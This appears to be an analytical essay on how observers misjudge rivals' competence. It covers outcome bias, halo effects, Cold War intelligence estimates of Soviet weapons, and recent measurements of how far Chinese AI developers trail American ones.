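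In the last experiment, better reasoning came with worse outcomes. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. The classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then from the half-red one. Drawing a red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it and drawing a black card is a reason to leave, so switching after a loss was better reasoned than switching after a win. Among students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. Among those who read that the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

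The effect on judgements of competence was smaller. In the fourth experiment, 29 students predicted the doctor's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and a good outcome raised their predictions by only 3.4 points. Each student saw the same decision with both outcomes, so they could try to be consistent.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so they can't show whether people give too much praise for success or too much blame for failure.

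Most participants in the replication thought that they should take the outcome into account. That is generally reasonable, because an outsider usually knows less than the person who made the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the actor had private information, especially if the actor has a motive to hide it. AI developers meet both conditions, so an outsider who learns that a model has caused harm should suspect that the company had some warning. But the outcome should not count as much against the company once internal records have shown what it knew.

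Outcome bias also appears outside the laboratory. Aiyer and colleagues cite research finding that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the margin was so narrow that the result was weak evidence about how good the strategy was.

Company boards also seem to reward luck. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, separated company performance caused by events outside the chief executive's control, such as changes in the oil price, from the rest. Chief executives' pay rose about as much for a dollar earned through luck as for any other dollar. Luck raised pay less where a large shareholder sat on the board, which suggests that someone with a strong interest in judging the executive correctly can reduce the problem.

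Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman later found the same pattern among American energy companies. *As Luck Would Have It*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that a 10% rise in the oil price raised executive pay by 2%. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded for Luck?* reports that pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down. This is weaker evidence of misjudgement than the experiments. A board may know that the oil price caused the company's success and still pay its executives more, because rival firms are trying to hire them during a boom or because they influence their own pay.

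### The halo effect

Success also changes how people describe a company's other qualities. The halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression affect judgements of separate qualities. Phil Rosenzweig applied the idea to business in *The Halo Effect* (2007). In 2000, when the network equipment maker Cisco was one of the most valuable companies in the world, journalists praised its attention to customers, its culture and its skill at buying other firms. After its share price collapsed, they described it as arrogant towards customers and careless in its acquisitions, although little about its methods had changed.

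Rosenzweig could not rule out that the journalists had learnt something real from the collapse. Barry Staw ruled out that kind of explanation in an experiment published in 1975. Groups of students forecast a company's sales and earnings, and Staw told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and the others that they had done badly. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and stronger motivation than members of the other groups.

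The halo effect can make one piece of evidence look like several. An analyst who sees that a developer has good models may infer that it also has a strong culture, clear strategy and disciplined management, and then become confident because the four findings agree. Measures not inferred from product success, such as staff turnover or the share of announced deadlines the company met, are better evidence of how well it is run.

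Books and articles about successful companies also mislead readers, because they leave out the companies that did the same things and failed. In an experiment reported in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, participants saw successful firms founded either only by college dropouts or only by graduates, then bet on which kind of founder would succeed. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout, even though participants recognised that the examples were a biased selection.

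### When the biggest winner is not the best

A better result does not necessarily imply more skill when some actors take bigger gambles than others, though in the simple model it always implies at least slightly more. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They tested this on three years of forecasts of interest rates, inflation and similar quantities, which the Wall Street Journal collected from professional economists. The economist with the most correct extreme predictions had by far the worst record overall.

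For example, suppose an outcome has mean 0 and variance 1, and two forecasters see the same clue, which equals the outcome plus an error that also has variance 1. Half of the clue's variance is error, so the careful forecaster halves the clue, while the other overreacts and repeats it unchanged. When the outcome is 2, which is unusually high, the overreacting forecaster has a 50% chance of predicting 2 or more, and the careful one has about a 2% chance. Over all outcomes, though, the overreacting forecaster's mean squared error is 1 and the careful one's is 0.5. The overreacting forecaster predicts 2 or more about 8% of the time, while such outcomes occur about 2% of the time, but an audience that remembers only the hits will not notice the false alarms. Somebody who correctly foresaw one surprising advance in AI therefore deserves extra trust only if the rest of their forecasts hold up.

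Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, extend the argument from forecasts to performance. Suppose skill has a variance of 1 in every market, while luck has a variance of 1 in half of them and 24 in the other half, where early popularity attracts more popularity. An observer sees a firm's result but not which kind of market it came from. A result 2 units above average probably came from a calm market, and the firm's expected skill is about 0.62. A result 6 units above average almost certainly came from a volatile market, where results depend mostly on luck, and the firm's expected skill is only 0.24.

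Pop music provides some evidence of this. Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 tended to place their next single between 40 and 45, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 did better with their next one. A next single is an imperfect measure of talent, and nobody has shown the same dip among AI developers, who are far too few to test for it. The argument applies most clearly to results that spread by word of mouth, such as the number of people who use a chatbot, and less to scores on a fixed set of problems, which do not rise because other people admire the model.

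### How firms judge their competitors

Rival firms have more expertise than most outsiders, but Edward Zajac and Max Bazerman argued in *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* (1991) that firms often fail to consider what their competitors know and how those competitors will decide. This would explain why whole industries build too many factories at once, and why buyers overpay for other companies.

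Bazerman and William Samuelson had studied the mistake in an earlier experiment. Participants offer to buy a company that is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and will accept any offer that covers it. Most people offer between $50 and $75. But an owner accepts $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. That averages $30, or $45 to the buyer. On average, buyers lose a quarter of any offer the owner accepts, and they miss this because they do not consider what they can infer from the acceptance.

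In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had players decide, without communicating, whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and each entrant ranked too low for a place lost $10, so entrants as a group lost money if more than five of them missed out on a place. Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and scores on a quiz or a set of puzzles decided it in others. More people entered when rank depended on skill. The difference was largest when volunteers had been told during recruitment that skill at trivia would matter. Those volunteers were confident because they knew a lot of trivia, but they forgot that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

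The players forecast the number of entrants fairly well, which counts against the idea that people forget their competitors. Many expected the average entrant to lose money but still expected to win themselves. A laboratory may likewise know how many others are training advanced models but underrate the people training them, who chose the field because they were good at it.

This error can also favour the observer's rivals. In experiments published by Don Moore and Daylian Cain in 2007, people entered contests too often when the quiz was easy and too rarely when it was hard. They knew how hard they found the questions but gave too little weight to everyone else facing the same ones. By that logic, engineers struggling with a difficult problem may overrate rivals who are struggling just as much. All of these studies used small stakes and participants who didn't know each other, so they show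 how the mistakes can arise, but not how common they are among firms that watch each other closely for years.

Outcome bias could also follow competitor neglect. A firm that has paid little attention to a rival will underrate it until the rival has a striking success. The firm may then take that success at face value and overrate the rival. Observers who changed their minds about DeepSeek, Google or Meta after a single release may have done the same.

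### What record would show skill

Results still provide some evidence of skill. Liu and Tsay acknowledge that the most successful are often both luckier and better than the rest, in which case imitating them is sensible. A lasting lead is also much harder to attribute to chance. If the leader of each round of releases were picked at random from five equally skilled developers, the chance that the first round's leader would also lead the next three would be (1/5)³, or less than 1%.

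That calculation again assumes that luck in one round is independent of luck in the next. If a leader has a 70% chance of keeping its position each round because it has more money, chips and users, its chance of leading three more rounds is 0.7³, or about one in three, even if it is no more skilled than its rivals. Longer records do not always solve this problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that when luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally enormous, repeatedly discarding the worst performers can eventually lower the average skill of those who remain.

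A developer's record would therefore be most convincing if its results stayed strong when the sources of luck changed. A developer that kept producing strong models after losing senior researchers, switching to different chips and changing its training methods would be hard to dismiss as lucky. Outperforming rivals with similar computing power would be even stronger evidence, since competence is what an actor achieves with the capability it has. Observers would need independent test scores on problems the developer had not seen, and a count of the models it abandoned. A developer that stated in advance how well its models would perform, and was usually right, would also show that it understood what it was doing.

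Safety records are harder to interpret because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, a careless one has a 10% chance, and an observer thinks a given developer is equally likely to be either. After a year without an accident, the probability that the developer is careless falls only from 50% to 48%. After a year with an accident, it rises to 83%. An accident therefore reveals much more than a year without one, and an observer who reacted strongly to an accident would not be showing outcome bias. It would take 17 years without an accident to bring the probability of carelessness below 20%, and few of today's AI developers have existed that long.

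## How well did analysts judge rivals in earlier technology races?

Historians can now compare what governments believed about their rivals' technology during the Second World War and the Cold War with what those rivals actually had. Analysts overrated their rivals in some of the best-known cases and badly underrated them in others.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. Germany started a uranium project that year. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons why German leaders did not turn the project into a crash programme in June 1942. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too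 long to affect the war. Germany was short of materials and labour. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

The Allied scientists were right about Germany's scientific capability, but they overestimated what its war economy could spare and misjudged what its leaders would choose to do. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little Germany had achieved, but the American project continued. Only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because the German threat had gone.

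The overestimate of Germany's bomb program persisted for decades. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. In fact, his group had never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done in December 1942.

### The bomber and missile gaps

Between 1954 and 1957, National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed judgements of the American intelligence agencies, credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers. Over the same period, the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union had only 30 of its M-4 heavy bombers in 1956 and never made more than 93. Abbot Smith, who had helped to run the office that wrote the estimates, recalled in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that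 analysts began forecasting Soviet heavy bombers in 1951 after identifying a single aircraft, of a type that nobody saw again.

The missile gap came next. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American estimates of the Soviet ICBM force then changed as follows.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
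|---|---|
| Summer 1958 | Several hundred missiles by 1960–61, and thousands later in the 1960s |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in service in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in service |

The 1958 figures come from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. A memorandum that the State Department later published gives the June range and adds that estimates within the intelligence agencies ran from "a few" to 125. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the last figure. Ellsberg recalls the 1961 estimate as four Soviet missiles, which is close to what historians now believe the Soviet Union had, at its one operational base. The declassified estimate was several times higher.

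Smith explained that analysts knew little beyond the fact that the test had succeeded, so they relied on American missile experts' opinions of how many ICBMs a country could build after a successful test. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) attributed the error more to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted about his missiles to mislead the West. Either way, analysts mainly misjudged Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union could probably have built many more ICBMs than it did, and analysts assumed it would build as many as it could.

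The CIA's internal history *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) credits estimates from late 1959 with starting to correct the mistake. Those estimates gave priority to the number of launchers, which limits how many missiles a country can fire at once. Satellite photographs settled the argument two years later.

Wohlstetter also pointed out that Americans overrated the Soviet ICBM force but underrated the number of shorter-range missiles the Soviet Union would aim at Europe. By 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. American analysts had assumed that Soviet planners would worry about America first.

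### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that would use many processors at once, draw logical inferences and understand ordinary speech. The following year, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million in public and private money. The American defence research agency DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent roughly $1 billion over a decade, and rival American computer companies pooled some of their research.

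By 1992 Japan had spent about $400 million and had working parallel machines that hardly anyone wanted to buy. Ordinary workstations had become so fast that special hardware for logical inference had little advantage. The ministry offered its software to anyone for free.

Japan had announced its aims, so foreigners judged its intentions correctly. But they overrated its competence, probably because of a halo effect from its success in cars and memory chips. They also overrated the technology. Strategic Computing missed many of its own targets for intelligent machines, so Japan's researchers were not unusually weak. Observers who overrate an approach will also overrate every rival that adopts it, and they can appear to have misjudged only the rival. The Western programmes still trained researchers and paid for useful work on parallel computing and speech recognition.

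### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most US intelligence agencies also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors from the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles. They concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical weapons around the same time.

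The analysts greatly overestimated Iraq's weapons, but they were not entirely wrong about what its leader wanted. The inspectors believed that Saddam Hussein hoped to revive some of his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. He gave ambiguous signals, partly because he wanted Iran to think he was still armed. Analysts took his evasiveness as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but it was weak evidence, because he would have been evasive whether he had weapons or was bluffing.

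Analysts had made the opposite mistake about Iraq a decade earlier. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further advanced than Western agencies had believed. The presidential commission that investigated the 2002 estimate thought this experience had made analysts more willing to assume the worst.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The earliest date on which a bomb was "remotely possible", in the words of Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, was mid-1950. The office repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later, ten months before the earliest date and almost four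 years before the most probable one. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, analysts still gave mid-1953 as the likely date three days before President Truman announced the test. Steury observes that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate as the analysts did more work.

The analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, reasoned that the Soviet Union had little high-grade uranium ore and that its programme would take about as long as the American one. But Soviet scientists knew from the start that a bomb would work, had help from spies and German specialists, and had found usable ore in the Urals.

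Evidence against the forecast had reached the CIA by early 1947. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made between 3 and 5 tons a year. So much pure calcium had no likely use except to extract uranium metal, and Steury reports that it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw that this was far more uranium than the known Soviet ore could supply, but they kept their estimate of the ore and concluded that the programme must be going badly.

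The same office that misjudged capability judged intentions well. Throughout the late 1940s it argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, and later research supports that view. An analyst's record on a rival's intentions may therefore be a poor guide to their record on its technology.

The Soviet Union also tested a hydrogen bomb earlier than analysts expected. In March 1953 analysts estimated that it might be able to test a thermonuclear device by mid-1955. According to Smith, analysts warned in another estimate on 18 August that a test could happen at any time. The Soviet Union had carried one out six days earlier.

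### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

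Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had underestimated both the Soviet Union's capability and its willingness to break the Biological Weapons Convention on such a scale.

Soviet leaders made the opposite mistake. According to Belfield, they thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat, which was at least part of why they cheated. Mirror-imaging could explain both errors, with each government expecting its rival to disarm or cheat as it had itself.

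### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

After the missile gap closed, many experts believed that American officials habitually exaggerated Soviet strength. To test this, Wohlstetter collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress from 1962 on. He found 51 forecasts whose target dates had passed by mid-1972. Each gave a range, which he compared with later official counts of what the Soviet Union had deployed.

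| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range was too high | 0 of 11 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 14 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 51 |
| Top of the range was too high | 2 of 11 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 11 | 9 of 51 |
| Middle of the range as an average share of the outcome | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% | |

These figures make the forecasts look better than they were, because many of the weapons already existed or were under construction when the Secretary made the forecast. After roughly adjusting for this, Wohlstetter found that the increase in ICBMs averaged three times the forecast, and the increase in submarine missiles twice the forecast.

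The earliest forecast of Soviet ICBMs was fairly good. In February 1962 analysts predicted 350 to 650 launchers by mid-1967, and there turned out to be 570. But confidence that the Soviet Union would stay behind then grew. According to a document published by the State Department, in October 1963 analysts estimated the operational force at 105 to 120 launchers and lowered their near-term forecast somewhat. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said in an interview that nothing suggested the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. It later had more missiles than the United States. Everybody knew it could build them, so the error was chiefly about its intentions. In Wohlstetter's view, American strategists believed a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack and assumed Soviet leaders believed the same.

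The small number of forecasts that were too high is strong evidence that officials underrated this Soviet build-up. It is much weaker evidence of a general habit of underrating rivals, because the 51 forecasts were far from independent. The Secretary made new forecasts of the same four forces each year, and a single Soviet decision to build more ICBMs could have made most of the ICBM forecasts too low. If the forecasts had been independent, and each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of two or fewer being too high would have been less than one in a trillion.

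Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone raised a different objection in a reply printed with Wohlstetter's second article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). They complained that nobody seriously believed American overestimates were "invariable", and that Wohlstetter had counted only launchers and aircraft. In the same years, American officials had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the pace of China's missile programme, and had expected Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads too early. They had also overestimated Soviet missile defences. In 1967 McNamara decided to plan for such defences around the major Soviet cities by the early 1970s, but only Moscow ever had them. Halperin and Stone suspected that the government had declassified the numbers that suited Wohlstetter's case and kept the others secret.

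Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, gave figures from memory in another reply. American analysts had once expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. It deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and apparently no short-range ones. Nitze did not think the forecast had been unreasonable. The United States had responded to it by putting several warheads on each missile, and he believed this had persuaded the Soviet Union to drop defences that would no longer work. If he was right, the forecast turned out wrong partly because the United States acted on it.

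### Why a list of cases cannot give an error rate

Most of these cases are famous because somebody made a serious mistake. Suppose analysts make 1,000 estimates and get 50 badly wrong, 25 of them too high and 25 too low. If historians write about ten of the overestimates and three of the underestimates, their readers will see 13 failures and no successes. They may conclude that analysts are usually wrong and usually exaggerate, though only 5% of the estimates are badly wrong and half of those are too low.

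Historians are more likely to notice an overestimate that led to a large weapons programme, because it leaves behind budgets, memoirs and regrets, than an underestimate that did no harm. People also remember failed estimates as more confident than they were. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wrote that a September 1962 estimate had advised "without reservation" that the Soviet Union would not turn Cuba into a strategic base. Smith replied that the estimate was laboured and inconclusive, and had never even stated that the Soviet Union would "probably" not do so, although he admitted that it gave that impression.

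To avoid this problem, a study has to choose estimates by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Smith tried to score every judgement but gave up. He reckoned that about twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgements, most of them so easy that getting them right proved nothing. Many others were impossible to check because they were about what would happen if the United States did something it never did.

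Some studies came closer. Between 1955 and 1962, American intelligence agencies conducted nearly 150 reviews covering most of their estimates, and found most of the main conclusions sound. But they were judging their own work, apparently without a common standard, and they gave no percentages. The CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* reviewed a single year's main estimates five years later, leaving out minor judgements and those that were hard to check. The reviewers acknowledged that their marking was subjective. Wohlstetter also followed a rule in his count, including every long-term forecast of the kind he had chosen. His dispute with Halperin and Stone was about whether that choice was fair.

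Smith offered a small sample of forecasts, covering the Soviet weapons he thought most important to foresee. In 1950 analysts forecast jet medium bombers for 1952, and the bombers arrived in 1954. In 1954 they expected an ICBM to be ready for series production in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and it entered service in 1960. In 1959 they expected missile defences between 1963 and 1966, and Moscow's began working in 1968. In 1965 they forecast missiles with several independently aimed warheads for 1970 to 1975, and the Soviet Union deployed its first in 1974, five years after Smith wrote. He was defending his own office, and another author might have picked different weapons, but the forecasts he listed were not obviously biased towards dates that were too early or too late.

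A 1958 review of more than 80 estimates about the Soviet Union identified three serious errors, all political, including the failure to foresee the 1956 uprisings in Eastern Europe. Its author traced them to a reluctance to believe that anything in the Soviet bloc would change. This reluctance would make analysts underrate a rival that was speeding up and overrate one that was slowing down.

### Do overestimates cause races?

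In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on arms races, Belfield and Christian Ruhl base their warning about needless races on the German bomb and the missile gap. Belfield thinks that fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that the missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years.

The second claim is probably too strong. The United States was already developing ICBMs when an official panel, the Gaither committee, warned of a Soviet lead. Belfield's own timeline includes a failed American ICBM test in June 1957, five months before that warning. The United States also deployed most of its ICBMs, eventually more than a thousand, after learning in 1961 that the gap did not exist. A continuing overestimate of Soviet ICBM numbers therefore cannot explain this build-up, though momentum from the earlier fear may explain part of it.

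Wohlstetter denied that overestimates reliably produce races. A government that expects its rival to build a great deal may decide that competing is pointless, as McNamara did when he argued against a large defence of American cities. An underestimate can also encourage spending. In the early 1950s the United States invested heavily in defences against bombers, partly because its planners thought Soviet ICBMs were many years away. The argument still matters in American politics, where the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), building on Wohlstetter's work, complains that critics of American weapons programmes nearly always blame those programmes for provoking a rival.

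A mistaken estimate also does not prove that the decision was a mistake. The journalist Joseph Alsop, who said he had coined the phrase "missile gap", replied to Wohlstetter that about 30% of intelligence officers still feared a gap in October 1960. Doing nothing, he wrote, was like taking a 30% chance of national destruction. That does not follow, because the share of officers who feared a gap was not the probability that one existed, and a Soviet lead might not have led to an attack. But he was right that even a modest chance of catastrophe can justify an expensive precaution. A government should build if

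p × L > C

where p is the probability that the rival is ahead, L is the loss that building would prevent if so, and C is the cost of building. With p at 0.3, L at 100 and C at 5, building is clearly worthwhile. Alsop counted only the money in C, while Belfield and Ruhl also count the danger that the new weapons create. If that adds 30 to the cost, C becomes 35 and the government should wait. Their disagreement with Alsop is therefore less about how often analysts exaggerate than about how dangerous the precaution is.

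Belfield mentions the Soviet atomic bomb as a case where a rival was underestimated, but such cases limit how far a government can rely on the lessons of the German bomb and the missile gap, where rivals were overestimated. In 1949 the United States was planning around a nuclear monopoly that was about to end. In the 1970s and 1980s Western countries relied on a treaty that the Soviet Union was secretly breaking. A government that had responded to the missile gap by discounting all alarming reports would have done worse in both cases. Belfield and Ruhl's advice to find out whether a race exists is easier to defend, because better intelligence helps prevent both overestimates and underestimates.

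### Overestimates after a shock

Wohlstetter suggested that an error, once public, encourages a swing to the opposite extreme. American judgements of Soviet strategic weapons seem to fit. Analysts underestimated Soviet progress on the atomic bomb before 1949, overestimated bombers in the mid-1950s and ICBMs after Sputnik, and then underestimated missile numbers in the 1960s. In the 1970s they swung back to overestimating. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, even though the country was adding about 500 a year, a pace that would have produced roughly half as many. It ended up with a little over 6,000. Judgements of Iraq before 1991 and in 2002 follow the same pattern.

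There are too few cases to be confident. The errors in the five Soviet judgements switched between too high and too low three times out of a possible four. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, regardless of the one before, there would have been a 31% chance of three or more switches. The hydrogen bomb also does not fit the pattern, because analysts underrated it less than four years after the shock of the first Soviet atomic test.

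Halperin and Stone proposed that American errors depended on the stage a technology had reached. Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make a breakthrough, then too quick to assume that it could mass-produce the result, and finally surprised by how long production continued. This pattern explains the hydrogen bomb case, and how the same officials could underrate Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s, when production was well under way, while overrating missile defences, which were new. A general swing towards complacency would have lowered both forecasts. The warhead projections, made after Halperin and Stone wrote, also fit the pattern, because the Soviet Union had only just started to deploy missiles with several warheads.

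But they devised the pattern after seeing most of the cases, and it covers only one country's view of one rival. It also doesn't fit the case of Japan's computers well, because Western observers were quick to expect a breakthrough that never came. If the pattern does apply more widely, people who call a rival's new AI model a "Sputnik moment" will tend to be those who had doubted the rival could build it, and they will now overestimate how fast the rival can expand.

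## Have observers overrated or underrated rival AI developers?

Chinese AI developers are a good test of whether observers are repeating the errors of the Cold War, because many officials, executives and analysts have given numerical estimates of how far these developers trail American ones. Some underrated Chinese developers before January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model, and others have overrated them since. The estimates are hard to check because even measurements of the gap made in the spring and summer of 2026 range from about three to eight months.

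### What counts as a gap

Most estimates measure how many months ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. Performance jumps when a new model is released, so the answer depends on how the analyst matches the models. Suppose the best American model scored 100 in January, its successor scored 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 106 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if we match it to the January model, but three months behind if we match it to the July model, which it has not quite equalled. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 106 in the second half of April, which makes the lag about five and a half months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines because they do not favour either side, but concedes that they can hide a sudden change in the trend.

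Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its rule for measuring the lag would give three months in this example. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four months to 14 and was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. In December 2025 the lag was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

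Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Between January and May 2026, the best open models were four months behind on average. This estimate leniently counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it might plausibly be as good, given the uncertainty in both scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. The gap between open and closed models is only roughly a gap between China and the United States, because American companies also publish open models and China's Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

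Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low, because developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) includes tests in its evaluations that developers could not have practised on. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests that DeepSeek chose to report implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones that flattered DeepSeek. But it is an American agency judging a Chinese company, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the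 AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI's data show the gap widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady.

Other analysts report the gap as a percentage of the leader's score. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that the gap was 3% by October, with DeepSeek scoring 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic scoring 83.4. A month later, the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 28%.

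Percentages depend on how hard the questions are. In CAISI's model, the probability that an AI model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Suppose an American model has a capability of 3 and a Chinese model has a capability of 1. On easy tasks (difficulty −2), they look almost equal, succeeding 99% and 95% of the time. On hard tasks (difficulty 2), they succeed 73% and 27% of the time. CAISI's results follow this pattern. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of competition maths problems, and 44 against 78 on a private test of translating software between programming languages.

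*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures only hacking ability. It estimates that recent open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which requires many steps in the right order, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to this second comparison because it used few such simulations.

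A developer can also be only a few months behind and still have a much less capable model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 had matched an American model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, but Anthropic had already released a model that scored 60.

### Claims and measurements compared

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, came to think he had underrated Chinese AI developers. In an interview that appears to date from late 2024, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said that a meeting had convinced him China was two to two and a half years behind, but that new Chinese models had since proved him wrong. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported in November that he now thought the United States was falling behind.

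OpenAI's staff have given at least two estimates of the company's lead. Katrina Mulligan, who manages its relations with military and intelligence officials, recalled a briefing for senior US officials before the company released its first reasoning model, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI then estimated its lead over all its competitors, not just Chinese ones. Another OpenAI representative gave the Brunswick Social Value Review (2025) a much wider range.

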